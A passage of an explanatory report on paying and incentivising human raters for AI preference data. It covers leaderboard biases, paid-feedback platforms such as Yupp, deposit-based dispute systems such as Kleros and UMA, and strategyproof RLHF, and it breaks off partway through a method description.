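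Picking the best of many scores inflates the result through luck, but the two sides disagree about how much. Arena replied that the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. That figure is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a chance error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would typically score about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of the time instead of 50%, but it can still change a model's place. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, lists four models sharing third place with scores less than 10 points apart.

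Arena's reply addresses luck but not a more lasting advantage of private testing. The 27 versions presumably differed, so a developer could find the one whose style voters liked best. That version would also do well in new votes, because voters really do prefer it. If they prefer it for its length or flattery, private testing lets developers select for those traits.

Access to votes and requests helps in the same way. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style requests. They interpret this as a risk that models will overfit, improving on Arena without becoming better in general.

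They recommend that Arena publish every score, limit private versions to perhaps three at a time, retire models evenly, choose pairs of models whose ranking is least certain, and list every model it removes. All five changes constrain Arena and the developers, who have far more to gain from a vote than the voter does. Some people vote dishonestly to promote a model, and paying voters more would not remove that motive.

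### Who votes and what influences them

Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data, built its Showdown leaderboard into a chat application. The application sometimes offers a user a second answer from a hidden rival model. The user can decline before seeing either answer. If she accepts, she picks one or marks both as good or both as bad. The conversation continues with the winner, so her choice affects at least the next few messages.

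This stake did not stop users from favoring long answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, but only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also tended to prefer answers that had more formatting or took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Long answers are often more useful, so we can't tell from these figures how much users relied on length as a shortcut for judging quality.

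Scale AI corrects for bias statistically by adding the differences in length, formatting and loading time to the Bradley-Terry formula, then ranking models by what remains. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. This method requires no bonus payments and corrects for a bias shared among raters, which bonuses might miss. It can also overcorrect. If a model's answers are longer because they include more of what people need, the adjustment removes part of the model's real advantage along with the bias.

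The people on these sites are not representative of the public. Among Showdown's users, 88.6% have a college degree and the median age is 31. The French government also runs a comparison site, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that the site's leaderboard reflects which requests people make, who uses the site and who chooses to take part. It calls the rankings indicative and says their main purpose is exploratory and educational.

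The recruitment site Prolific corrects for this on its leaderboard, *HUMAINE*, by weighting results to match a target population. If a group makes up 5% of the participants but 20% of the population, its answers count four times as much. Weighting only corrects for traits that the company records, such as age, so it can't fix a difference between people who enjoy comparing chatbots and people of the same age who would never do it.

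### Estimating care without paying for it

Golden questions and repeated items don't suit a public chatbot, because users ask their own questions and won't answer the same one twice just to help the company. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li propose that the company instead show each user answers from two models, one known to be stronger than the other, and record how often the user picks the stronger model's answer.

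The method applies the coin-flip model to these picks. Let μ be the share of cases in which careful users prefer the stronger model's answer. If μ is 74%, a fully careful user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, while one who is careful only a fifth of the time does so about 27 times. The method starts from a guess about how care varies across users, uses that guess and each person's record to estimate that person's care, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

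The company has to get μ from another source, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be careful on every vote with μ at 60%, or careful on a fifth of them with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. With 30 examples, the estimate could easily be off by 8 percentage points. If all users have the same μ and the same number of votes, an error of that size changes their estimated care but not their order, because the method ranks them by how often they pick the stronger model.

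Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. They generated careful choices with a reward model and careless ones at random. They removed the 20% of users with the lowest estimated care, then trained a language model on the remaining labels. The table shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version. The last column shows what filtering could achieve if the company knew each user's true level of care.

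| Models that wrote the two answers | μ | All labels | Estimated care | True care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter works only when there is a real difference between the models, because otherwise careful and careless users look the same. If the difference is very large, though, the weaker answers are too poor to teach the model much. In the four main comparisons, which used two sets of requests and two assumptions about how users' care varies, filtering raised the win rate by 4, 6, 6 and 1 percentage points. Cai and Li also report that average reward scores improved by more than 10%, but a percentage change in these scores means little because their zero point is arbitrary.

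The simulated users were careless in exactly the way the method assumes, but real users probably aren't. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one will look exceptionally careful, while the filter will remove someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's shorter answers, along with the people who click at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users, or taking their requests into account, when μ differs between them, which would help if the company can identify the right groups.

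Real users may also vote too rarely. About 60% of Showdown's users took part in three or fewer comparisons. If a fully careful person picks the stronger model 74% of the time (μ = 74%), someone that careful who votes three times still has a one-in-six chance of picking the weaker model at least twice. The company can't solve this by keeping only frequent voters, because it would lose most of its data. People with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of Showdown's votes.

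Cai and Li mention that a company could use the estimates to award credits or badges for careful feedback. That would give users something to gain from their votes, but also a reason to guess which answer came from the stronger model and vote for it even if they preferred the other.

### How Yupp paid its users

Yupp, which opened to the public in June 2025, gave people free access to hundreds of models and paid them for comparing the answers. It raised $33 million from investors, led by the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, and sold the resulting data to AI developers. Users spent credits to make requests and earned them by giving feedback. Christopher (2025), in *Yupp*, reported that a request normally cost 50 credits and that users needed at least 6,000 to make a withdrawal.

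According to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, 1,000 Yupp credits were worth $1, and users could withdraw up to $10 a day and $50 a month. After each round of feedback, users scratched a digital card that usually revealed between 0 and 250 credits. The reviewer made $6 in about half an hour, but estimated the usual return at $1 to $5 an hour. The exchange rate may have varied, because the reviewer in PaidFromSurveys' *Yupp.ai Review* saw a payout method that gave only $0.20 for 1,000 credits.

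Few people can have earned much. Yupp eventually had 1.3 million users, so even if it had paid them all of its investors' $33 million, they would have received an average of about $25 each. Most users' main reward was probably free access to models that normally require a subscription.

Yupp said it paid for quality, and SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) reported at the launch that better feedback would earn more credits. Users could see little of how the company judged quality. The Tom's Guide reviewer noticed that selecting more reasons for a choice, such as clarity or depth, earned more, but the amounts otherwise seemed so random that it was hard to be sure of anything. Christopher also complained that credits arrived sporadically.

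Users therefore had a clear reason to give more feedback but only a vague one to give accurate feedback. They wrote their own requests, so Yupp had no answer key for most of them. If careful reading costs a user $0.10 in effort, as in the earlier examples, it has to earn her at least 100 more credits on average than clicking at random and ticking several reasons. She would also have to notice the difference, and random rewards make that hard, though they may keep people coming back. If every amount from 0 to 250 credits were equally likely and careful feedback added 20 credits on average, she would need about 200 cards for careful feedback and 200 for careless feedback to detect the difference reliably.

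The caps and the minimum withdrawal probably limited abuse. A card worth 125 credits leaves 75 after the cost of the request, so a new account would need about 80 such rounds to reach 6,000 credits, apart from any credits it received on joining. That makes throwaway accounts tedious to run by hand. But the monthly cap applies to each account separately, so somebody who wants more than $50 has a reason to open a second one.

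*Investing in Yupp*, by Yupp's investor a16z crypto, argued that users would get incentives, developers would get reliable data, and a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, would let everyone check both. A signed record can show which account gave a label and that nobody changed it later, but not that the person behind the account read the answers.

### Whom the rewards attracted and why Yupp closed

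The rewards quickly attracted people who wanted to earn them. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025) appeared the day after the launch and advised readers to "think like Yupp, not like a bot". It recommended giving rich, consistent feedback and trying many of the site's features. Some readers may have given better feedback as a result. But the guide focused on what the company would value, and a reader following it could easily make requests she had no use for. She would then lose a user's main advantage over a hired labeller, which is knowing what she needs from the answer.

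Yupp announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing. TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reports that its co-founder and chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, blamed not finding a strong enough market for the product. According to a longer account of his statement, republished by Infinity Compliance, several AI developers were paying customers, but Gupta said that the field was moving from single models to agents, which use tools and outside services to carry out tasks. He thought this made it hard for a business built on crowdsourced comparisons to survive. The company returned its remaining money to investors.

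Nico, in *Paid to use AI*, adds that developers were spending more on specialists' labels than on broad consumer feedback, and that people tire of comparing answers when they mostly want one that works. Both would explain weak demand whether Yupp's labels were careful or careless, so the closure is poor evidence of how reliable the labels were.

A comparison with Arena would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published one that matched Yupp's rankings to Arena's for the same models and dates. Even close agreement would be weak evidence of how carefully people vote, because random votes shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. A researcher would need to compare the size of the gaps on similar requests, or have experts judge a sample of votes from each site. Gupta told SiliconANGLE that feedback from one user "may or may not be reliable" but that feedback from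 millions is a powerful signal. Collecting more votes does reduce the effect of random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias that users share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Contractors and the price of expertise

Developers also buy labels from companies that hire people to produce them. Sacra says that Scale AI grew out of ordinary data labelling and that Invisible, another supplier, pays trained raters by the hour. A third, Mercor, supplies doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates for $50 to $100 an hour.

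At those rates, a ten-minute comparison costs between $8 and $17, roughly 30 to 70 times the $0.25 a pair that *AlpacaFarm* paid. Extra care alone could not justify the difference. If careful people split 80:20 on a pair and 15% of ordinary workers' labels are random, a label from someone who is always careful but has no special knowledge carries about as much information as 1.6 ordinary labels. An expert at that price is worth hiring only for what she knows, on questions that ordinary workers would get wrong however carefully they read.

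Researchers can't tell from expert labels whether higher pay makes people more reliable, because the rate also pays for qualifications such as a medical degree, and companies usually give experts harder questions. Hourly pay doesn't ensure careful work either. An expert who is allowed five minutes for a comparison that needs fifteen is under the same pressure to skim as someone paid per task. If her employer can withhold her pay, the effect depends on whether it rejects unsupported answers or, like some clients on Mechanical Turk, unusual ones.

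Outsiders can rarely find out which of these a company does. Yupp's investors complained that AI companies keep their data and training processes secret. They had a commercial reason to say so, but that secrecy does make contractors' labels harder to study than Arena's.

### Chatbots and duplicate accounts

Payment gives people a reason to produce labels without doing the work. Someone with a daily target or a fee per task saves time by asking a chatbot which response to choose. An unpaid Arena voter gains nothing by doing so, because she can close the page instead.

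In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a program that recognised machine-written text. The study was small, and chatbots are especially good at summarising, so the figure isn't an estimate for other periods or for other tasks such as preference labelling.

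The same methods would miss much of the problem in preference labelling, because a click on one of two answers leaves no text to examine. Developers could ask for a written reason, but signs of chatbot use in it might only mean that an honest labeller had tidied up her grammar. The loss is larger when the contractor is expensive. A developer that pays $12 for a specialist's judgement may receive a chatbot's, which it could have had for almost nothing. If the chatbot is related to the model in training, it may also share the errors that the specialist was supposed to catch.

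One person with ten accounts can make her labels look like ten independent opinions, so her errors seem better supported than they are. She can also exceed a per-account limit by spreading her labels across the accounts. Showdown admits only verified users and allows each person one account. This should make fake accounts harder to create, though a verified person can still give careless labels or copy them from a chatbot.

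### Separating the effect of pay from the effect of people

When a site starts paying for votes, it changes both how its existing users behave and who joins. These changes can affect reliability in opposite directions. Suppose volunteers choose at random on 20% of votes, and payment cuts this to 10%. Payment also attracts newcomers, who cast as many votes as the original users but choose at random on 60% of them. The site's overall rate of random votes rises to 35%, even though the original users choose at random half as often as before. Comparing all votes before and after the change would wrongly suggest that payment makes people careless.

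The extra votes would still have some value. On pairs where careful people split 80:20, doubling the number of votes this way would identify the leading answer about as well as getting 20% more votes from the original volunteers. If the newcomers all favoured long answers instead of choosing at random, the extra votes could make the ranking worse.

Comparing Arena with Yupp, or either with a contractor, has the same flaw on a larger scale, because the people, the requests and the models also differ. The earlier comparison of Planet Hunters volunteers with paid workers had this flaw too. These records support only more limited conclusions. Unpaid voters can agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with one another, at least when one model is clearly stronger. A service can have a very large number of users while paying them only small rewards. Developers have been willing to pay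 high rates for specialists, which suggests that they value knowledge they can't get from a crowd.

A site could separate the two effects with a fairly simple trial. It would advertise paid comparisons to a random half of its new visitors and free comparisons to the rest, then surprise a random half of those who signed up for free with the same payment. Comparing the surprised users with those who remained unpaid would show how payment affects people who would have come anyway, and comparing them with those who answered the paid advertisement would show whom payment attracts. Because people who come for money may also bring easier questions, all three groups would need to judge some of the same pairs, including several with errors that take effort to find.

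## Systems in which judges risk a deposit

A contractor or paid chatbot user who labels carelessly can lose future earnings, but not money she already has. The longest record of people staking their own money on contestable judgements comes from services outside AI that settle disputes on blockchains (shared records that are hard to alter). A smart contract is a blockchain program that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. People have to judge what the program cannot check, such as whether a website was well made or a truce was signed. Two services, Kleros and UMA, require those people to put up a deposit.

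### How Kleros pays its jurors

Kleros's design paper, *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021), uses the example of a dispute between Alice, who ordered a website, and Bob, who built it. Alice thinks the work is poor. A smart contract holds Bob's fee and names Kleros as the arbitrator.

1. Deposit. People who want to be jurors lock up, or "stake", some PNK, a token that Kleros issues. A token is a unit of value on a blockchain that people can buy and sell. Jurors choose a court that suits their skills, such as one for website quality.
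2. Selection. A program draws jurors at random, and someone who stakes twice as much is twice as likely to be drawn for each seat. The same person can fill two seats and cast two votes.
3. Vote. Each juror reads the evidence and submits her vote in scrambled form. She reveals it after the deadline, so the others cannot copy it. Some courts use open votes instead.
4. Reward and loss. Jurors who backed the winning side share the fees for their round and the deposits that the other jurors lose.
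5. Appeal. The losing party can pay for a new jury with twice as many members plus one, so a jury of three gives way to seven, then 15, then 31. The last verdict settles the pay of every earlier jury.

Suppose seven jurors each deposit $20, with a fee of $10 per juror, and vote five to two for Alice. The five share $70 in fees and $40 in lost deposits, or $22 each. If a larger jury rules for Bob on appeal, the two dissenters share $170 and the five lose their deposits. A juror who thinks her colleagues are wrong therefore has a reason to vote against them, if she expects somebody to pay for the appeal.

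Kleros's design relies on an observation by the economist Thomas Schelling. People who had to meet a stranger in New York, without arranging a place, most often chose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal at noon, because it seemed the obvious choice. Kleros's designers expect the honest verdict to be the obvious choice for jurors.

They also calculate how large the deposit must be. Let f be the fee per juror, D the deposit, e the cost of studying the case and M the number of jurors. A careful juror picks the winning side with probability p and a lazy one with probability t. If the other jurors are careful, the expected profits are

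$$\text{careful: } (f+D)\left[1-(1-p)^M\right]-D-e, \qquad \text{lazy: } \frac{t}{p}(f+D)\left[1-(1-p)^M\right]-D.$$

With three jurors, a $6 fee, $5 worth of effort and p = 80%, a juror who flips a coin loses money if the deposit is $10 or more, while a careful juror still makes a small profit. If a lazy juror can be right 70% of the time, perhaps because the court usually sides with customers, the deposit has to be about $40. A bonus of the same size would motivate a risk-neutral juror equally well, but a deposit also discourages people who plan to guess from taking part. The calculation fails if the other jurors use the same shortcut, because the shortcut then produces the winning vote.

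### The record of Kleros and UMA

There is little evidence of how accurate Kleros juries are. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied their error rate, so the idea that jurors converge on the truth remained a conjecture. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) reported that Kleros had "allegedly" settled more than a thousand disputes. Lesaege and colleagues, who designed Kleros, write that the incentives have largely worked as expected in experiments and in use. Official rates of unanimous votes and appeals are hard to find. Even a high rate of unanimity would be weak evidence of accuracy, since jurors earn money by agreeing.

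UMA settles disputes for Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by buying shares that pay out if they are right. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. A challenger puts up an equal bond. On Polymarket, a first challenge can restart the question, while a later one can lead to a vote among people who have staked UMA tokens. Votes count in proportion to tokens, an answer needs 65% to win, and voters in the minority pay a penalty.

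Challenges are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 challenges among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or 1%. Losing bettors have a strong reason to challenge a wrong answer, so the low rate suggests that most proposals on clear questions are right.

Many challenged questions are simple too. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54% of them, the voters decided somebody had proposed an answer too early. They chose "Yes" in 25%, "No" in 19% and "unknown" in 2%.

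*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) comes closest to an outside check on UMA's voters. Five language models were asked to settle 259 disputed markets using only information from before the vote. The best model agreed with the voters on 232 markets (90%), and the worst on 71%. An outside reader of the same evidence would therefore usually reach the same verdict. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a model and the voters can make the same mistake, and nobody established who was right in the 27 cases where the best model and the voters disagreed.

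### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. As Liu, Yang and colleagues recount, no qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed resolving it as "Yes". Another user challenged the proposal, but the token holders approved it.

*Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, attributes the result to one participant with about 25% of the voting power. That is well short of 65%, so other voters probably went along. *SoK* (2025), a review of prediction-market design, suggests that voters may do this because they are afraid to vote for the truth when they see large holders backing a wrong answer. If so, the penalty for being in the minority, which should make voters careful, would help the error spread.

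Malwa (2025) reported that Polymarket conceded the market had been settled too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds. Polymarket promised clearer rules. A newer version of UMA's contract can limit who may propose answers, although Nechepurenko cautions that the current list of approved proposers does not show who could propose in the past. Such a list could prevent many premature proposals, but it would not change how votes are distributed.

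### Disputes about wording

In later disputes, people mostly agreed on what had happened but argued about what the question meant. One market, with over $200 million in trading, asked whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the voters ruled that this was not a suit. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected accusations of manipulation.

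In 2026, Polymarket traders bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May, in a market with more than $60 million in trading. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* describes a vote on whether the sale alone had to happen by the deadline ("Yes") or the announcement did too ("No"). Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that Polymarket added a note to the market saying that later confirmation did not count. The market resolved to "No", and some traders sued Polymarket. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled the same month over whether an interim agreement was "permanent".

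A deposit gives voters a reason to predict which reading of "suit" or "permanent" will win, and a note from the company makes that prediction easy, but the deposit cannot settle what either word means. Preference labels have the same problem when the instructions don't define "better".

### Voters with bets on the result

UMA's voters pay a penalty if their label loses the vote, and many also have a stake in the outcome they are judging. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. It also found that at least one voter had money on the result in more than 300 of the previous year's disputes, or nearly one in five. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on a few traders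 who had lost bets. Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts led to a vote.

One voter, who calls himself Scout, defended betting on disputes he was helping to decide. He said voters without bets spent five minutes at most on research, while bettors had a reason to find the best answer. That may be true of bettors who study the question before choosing a side, but those who already own "Yes" shares have a reason to look for arguments for "Yes".

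Whether such a voter would vote against her own judgement depends on how much voting power she holds. Suppose she stands to win $5,000 if "Yes" prevails, and voting with the losing side would cost her $200. If she believes "No" is right and will probably win, she still gains on average by voting "Yes" if her vote has more than a 4% chance of changing the result. A small holder's vote almost never has that much influence, but a large holder's might.

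A large token holder who wins the vote pays no penalty, because the winning answer counts as correct and nobody reviews the vote. Liu, Yang and colleagues compared the money bet on about 3,000 disputed markets with the tokens that voters had staked. In 24 of the markets, the possible gain from a false result exceeded the value of the stake needed to control the vote. They propose letting anyone who posts a bond refer a suspect vote to a trusted reviewer, who could take the deposits of a dishonest majority. This resembles adding random expert checks to peer-based pay. It only works if the question has a correct answer, so they exclude ambiguous questions.

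### A bribe that costs nothing

In January 2015, before either service had a track record, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), an argument against paying voters to agree. He credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose A is true, and voters earn 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise. A briber promises 1.1 to everyone who votes B, but pays only if A wins.

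| Vote | Payment if A wins | Payment if B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B, without the bribe | 0 | 1 |
| B, with the promised bribe | 1.1 | 1 |

Voting for B now pays more whichever side wins, so even a voter who is certain that the bribe will fail does better by taking it. If all the voters care only about money, B wins and the briber pays nothing.

A deposit forces the briber to promise more. If voters in the minority also lose a deposit of 5, the bribe has to be more than 6. With 101 voters, the worst result for the briber is that A wins by 51 to 50. The briber would then owe the 50 losing voters 6.1 each, or 305 in total, compared with 55 for a bribe of 1.1 without deposits. Voters have to believe that the briber can pay. A briber without a reputation can lock the funds in a smart contract, so the main obstacle is having enough money.

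Appeals raise the cost of bribery further. A Kleros juror who takes a bribe loses her deposit if a later jury overrules her, so the briber has to be ready to pay ever larger juries. But jurors who expect the last jury to side with the briber have a reason to do so from the start. Buterin identified this weakness in a similar scheme, in which each round of voting decided who had earned money in the round before. Lesaege and colleagues propose, as a last resort, a vote of all token holders, after which the losing side could continue with its own copy of Kleros. They expect traders to see the attacker's copy as malicious, which would leave the attacker's tokens there worth little.

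Votes that stayed secret would defeat a bribe, because the briber could not tell whom to pay. Kleros scrambles votes, but they become public after the deadline, in time for the briber to check them. A juror can also prove her intentions earlier by setting up a smart contract that destroys a deposit of her own unless she votes a certain way, as the research forum post *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* explains. Kleros also presents jurors' anonymity as protection against bribery and intimidation. Anonymity makes threats harder, but a briber can make a public offer without knowing who the jurors are.

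The argument assumes that voters feel no obligation to be honest and that the briber can reach them. Buterin noted that Bitcoin has the same weakness in theory and has survived, perhaps because attackers doubt enough people would take the money. He thought such voting schemes might also work in practice.

### Votes in proportion to wealth

UMA weights each vote by the voter's staked tokens, so the option most voters prefer can lose. Suppose one holder has 40% of the stake and sixty others have 1% each. If the large holder and 11 of the small ones prefer B, then B gets 51% of the votes, although 49 of the 61 people (80%) prefer A. A reward model trained on the stake-weighted result would learn a small preference for B instead of a large one for A. If winning required 65% of the votes, the sixty small holders could not win even if they all agreed.

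Kleros weakens this effect but does not remove it. The large holder has a 40% chance of filling each seat, so she holds a majority on a jury of three 35% of the time and on a jury of 15 21% of the time. *Accord* gives every juror an equal say once the jury is drawn, but the large holder would still be chosen far more often than anybody else. Lesaege and colleagues also propose courts that admit only people on a register of verified humans and give each of them at most one vote per case.

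UMA's actual vote distribution is close to the example. *SoK* reports that five wallets, or accounts, held 45.6% of the votes and 13 held more than 65%. The number of wallets is an imperfect measure of the number of people, because one person can own several wallets and many people can pool their tokens. UMA.rocks, a service that pools tokens and lets a committee vote with them, cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes. People who join the pool don't have to study each case, but when the committee makes a mistake, all the pooled tokens are voted the wrong way.

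Unequal votes need not do much harm on a question of fact, and a large holder's vote might help to find the answer. Rich and poor voters can examine the same evidence, and a large holder who is honestly mistaken has the most to lose. If she cheats, outsiders can point to the evidence, as they did in the Ukraine case. On a question of taste, no evidence can show that she is wrong, and her vote replaces other people's preferences with hers.

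Penalties pressure people with minority tastes to misreport. They also increase the imbalance, because people whose taste differs from the large holder's lose money each time they are outvoted. If each vote transfers 1% of the losing side's stake to the winners, and everyone keeps voting honestly, the B side's share in the example grows from 51% to about 56% after ten votes.

Kleros claims to handle subjective questions. In a reply to a critic, published as Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, it contrasts the weight of a chicken with whether the chicken should win a beauty pageant, and places its own work nearer the second. But its jurors apply a court's written policies to evidence, as a judge does, which is more like labelling under detailed guidelines than saying which of two poems one prefers.

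### Deposits for AI labels

Sapien, an AI labelling project that takes deposits in its own tokens, has senior contributors judge the labels instead of holding a vote weighted by tokens. This avoids the problem of one voter holding 40% of the tokens, but whether contributors lose their deposits fairly then depends on the reviewers. The published penalties come from the company's own account of its rules, which doesn't show how accurate the labels are. To test whether deposits improve accuracy, the company would have to assign them at random, and outside experts would have to judge a sample of labels without knowing which ones were backed by deposits.

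A deposit in a project's own token also gains or loses value depending on how well the project does. If the token's price halves, so does the penalty for careless work. *SoK* describes a possible spiral in voting systems, in which a successful attack lowers the token's price and so makes the next attack cheaper.

UMA keeps costs down by accepting an answer unless somebody objects, but this would be hard to copy for preference labels. On Polymarket, every wrong answer costs some bettor money, so that bettor has a reason to find the mistake and risk $750 on a challenge. No one person loses a noticeable amount from a wrong preference label worth 25 cents, so the company collecting the labels would have to pay people to look for errors.

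## Labellers who misreport to steer the model

UMA's voters can stand to win more from their bets than they would lose for a wrong vote. A labeller can also have an outside interest that outweighs the penalty. She can know which answer is better and still pick the other because she wants the model to praise her product, share her politics or beat a rival. Paying her to be more careful does not help, because she is misreporting on purpose.

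Let G be what she would gain if the model behaved as she wants, and Δ the amount by which her false labels raise the chance of that. She misreports when

$$\Delta \times G \;>\; \text{the pay she expects to lose by lying}.$$

In the contract from the earlier examples, the company checks 10% of labels against an expert's and pays $3.33 for each check passed. A careful, honest labeller passes 80% of checks, and one who always reports the opposite of her judgement passes 20%, so each lie costs her an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × $3.33 = $0.20. Suppose 100 lies raise the chance of the result she wants by one percentage point. They cost $20, so lying pays for anyone with more than $2,000 at stake. To deter somebody with $1 million at stake, the company would have to pay $1,667 for each check passed, and honest labellers would then earn about $133 a label. A bonus for accuracy therefore deters only people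 with little at stake in the result. Golden questions deter even less if a labeller can recognise them, because she can answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a payment rule from economics, charges people more when their reports do more harm to others. People state what each outcome is worth to them, the outcome with the highest total wins, and anyone whose report changed the result pays an amount equal to the others' loss. Suppose long answers are worth $20 to Ana, and short ones are worth $25 to the other labellers combined. If Ana claims $30, she gets long answers but owes $25 for something worth $20 to her. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes versions of this rule for training language models. To use it, a company would have to bill people for their opinions, and those with more money would have more say.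 Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider such payments impractical and, in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a training method that removes the reason to lie.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a model she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that answers have features, such as detail and warmth, and that each labeller gives each feature a weight. Her score for an answer is the amount of each feature multiplied by its weight, added up over all the features. An honest labeller picks answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and a dishonest one labels as if she had different weights.

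Suppose the company chooses the style with the highest total score. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Style A offers 0.5 of each, while style B offers 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If Ana and Ben both report honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If Ana claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Her satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can manipulate a method designed to protect the least satisfied labeller in the same way.

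Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels without estimating weights for each person, but it can reward lying too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this to RLHF's resemblance to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose three labellers prefer B to A to C, and two prefer A to B to C. B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If the two who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 6 points and A wins.

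In the worst case, a single labeller who lies can do a great deal of damage. Suppose ten labellers each give accuracy a weight of 1. Style A scores 0.99 for accuracy, so its total is 9.9. Style B has no accuracy, but it has plenty of decorative formatting, which nobody cares about, and a trace of something an eleventh labeller likes. If she claims a weight of 10 on formatting, B's reported total is at least 10 and the company picks it. The labellers' real total satisfaction then falls from 9.9 to almost nothing.

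A labeller can appear to care ten times as much as the others about a feature by always picking the answer with more of it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller with a weight of 1 picks the answer with one more unit of the feature 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 10 picks it practically every time. The damage depends on this difference in weight, so a company could limit it by capping or equalising the weights, but that would also discount the preferences of people who really do care more.

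### What it costs to rule out lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction in the worst case, even with unlimited labels.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must always elect the same voter's favourite. The proof turns an election into a training problem by making each candidate an answer and each voter a labeller. A labeller's favourite answer is worth 1 to her, her second choice almost 1, and every other answer almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow the same labeller's preferences or exclude all but two of the answers.

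Suppose one of five labellers decides the outcome. Her favourite is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other four, while her second choice is worth nearly 1 to her and 1 to each of them. Choosing her favourite gives a total value of 1, when nearly 5 was possible. Picking the decider at random doesn't solve the problem. If each labeller has a different favourite that nobody else values, and all five value the same second choice almost as highly, every draw still gives a total of about 1 instead of nearly 5.

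Real preferences usually overlap more than this. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested the lottery on four sets of human choices, including comparisons of language model answers by 2,387 people. The lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total, but they also prove that the loss has no upper limit. The worst cases arise when a few people feel strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees, because the lottery ignores how strongly anyone feels.

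Their analysis also identifies conditions under which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. If a model gives each answer about as often as labellers pick it, training on pooled labels has the same effect on average as drawing a labeller at random for each question. Labellers who always pick the same answer to a given question can't exaggerate their preference, so honesty is their best choice. This result assumes that the model faces the same kinds of question in use as in training. It also fails if the developer generates several answers and keeps only the highest-scoring one, because a few false labels can then change which answer everybody gets.

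### Using the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the k-fold loss by adding assumptions. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a person's labels.)

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from her own labels.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate. More labels make the range narrower.
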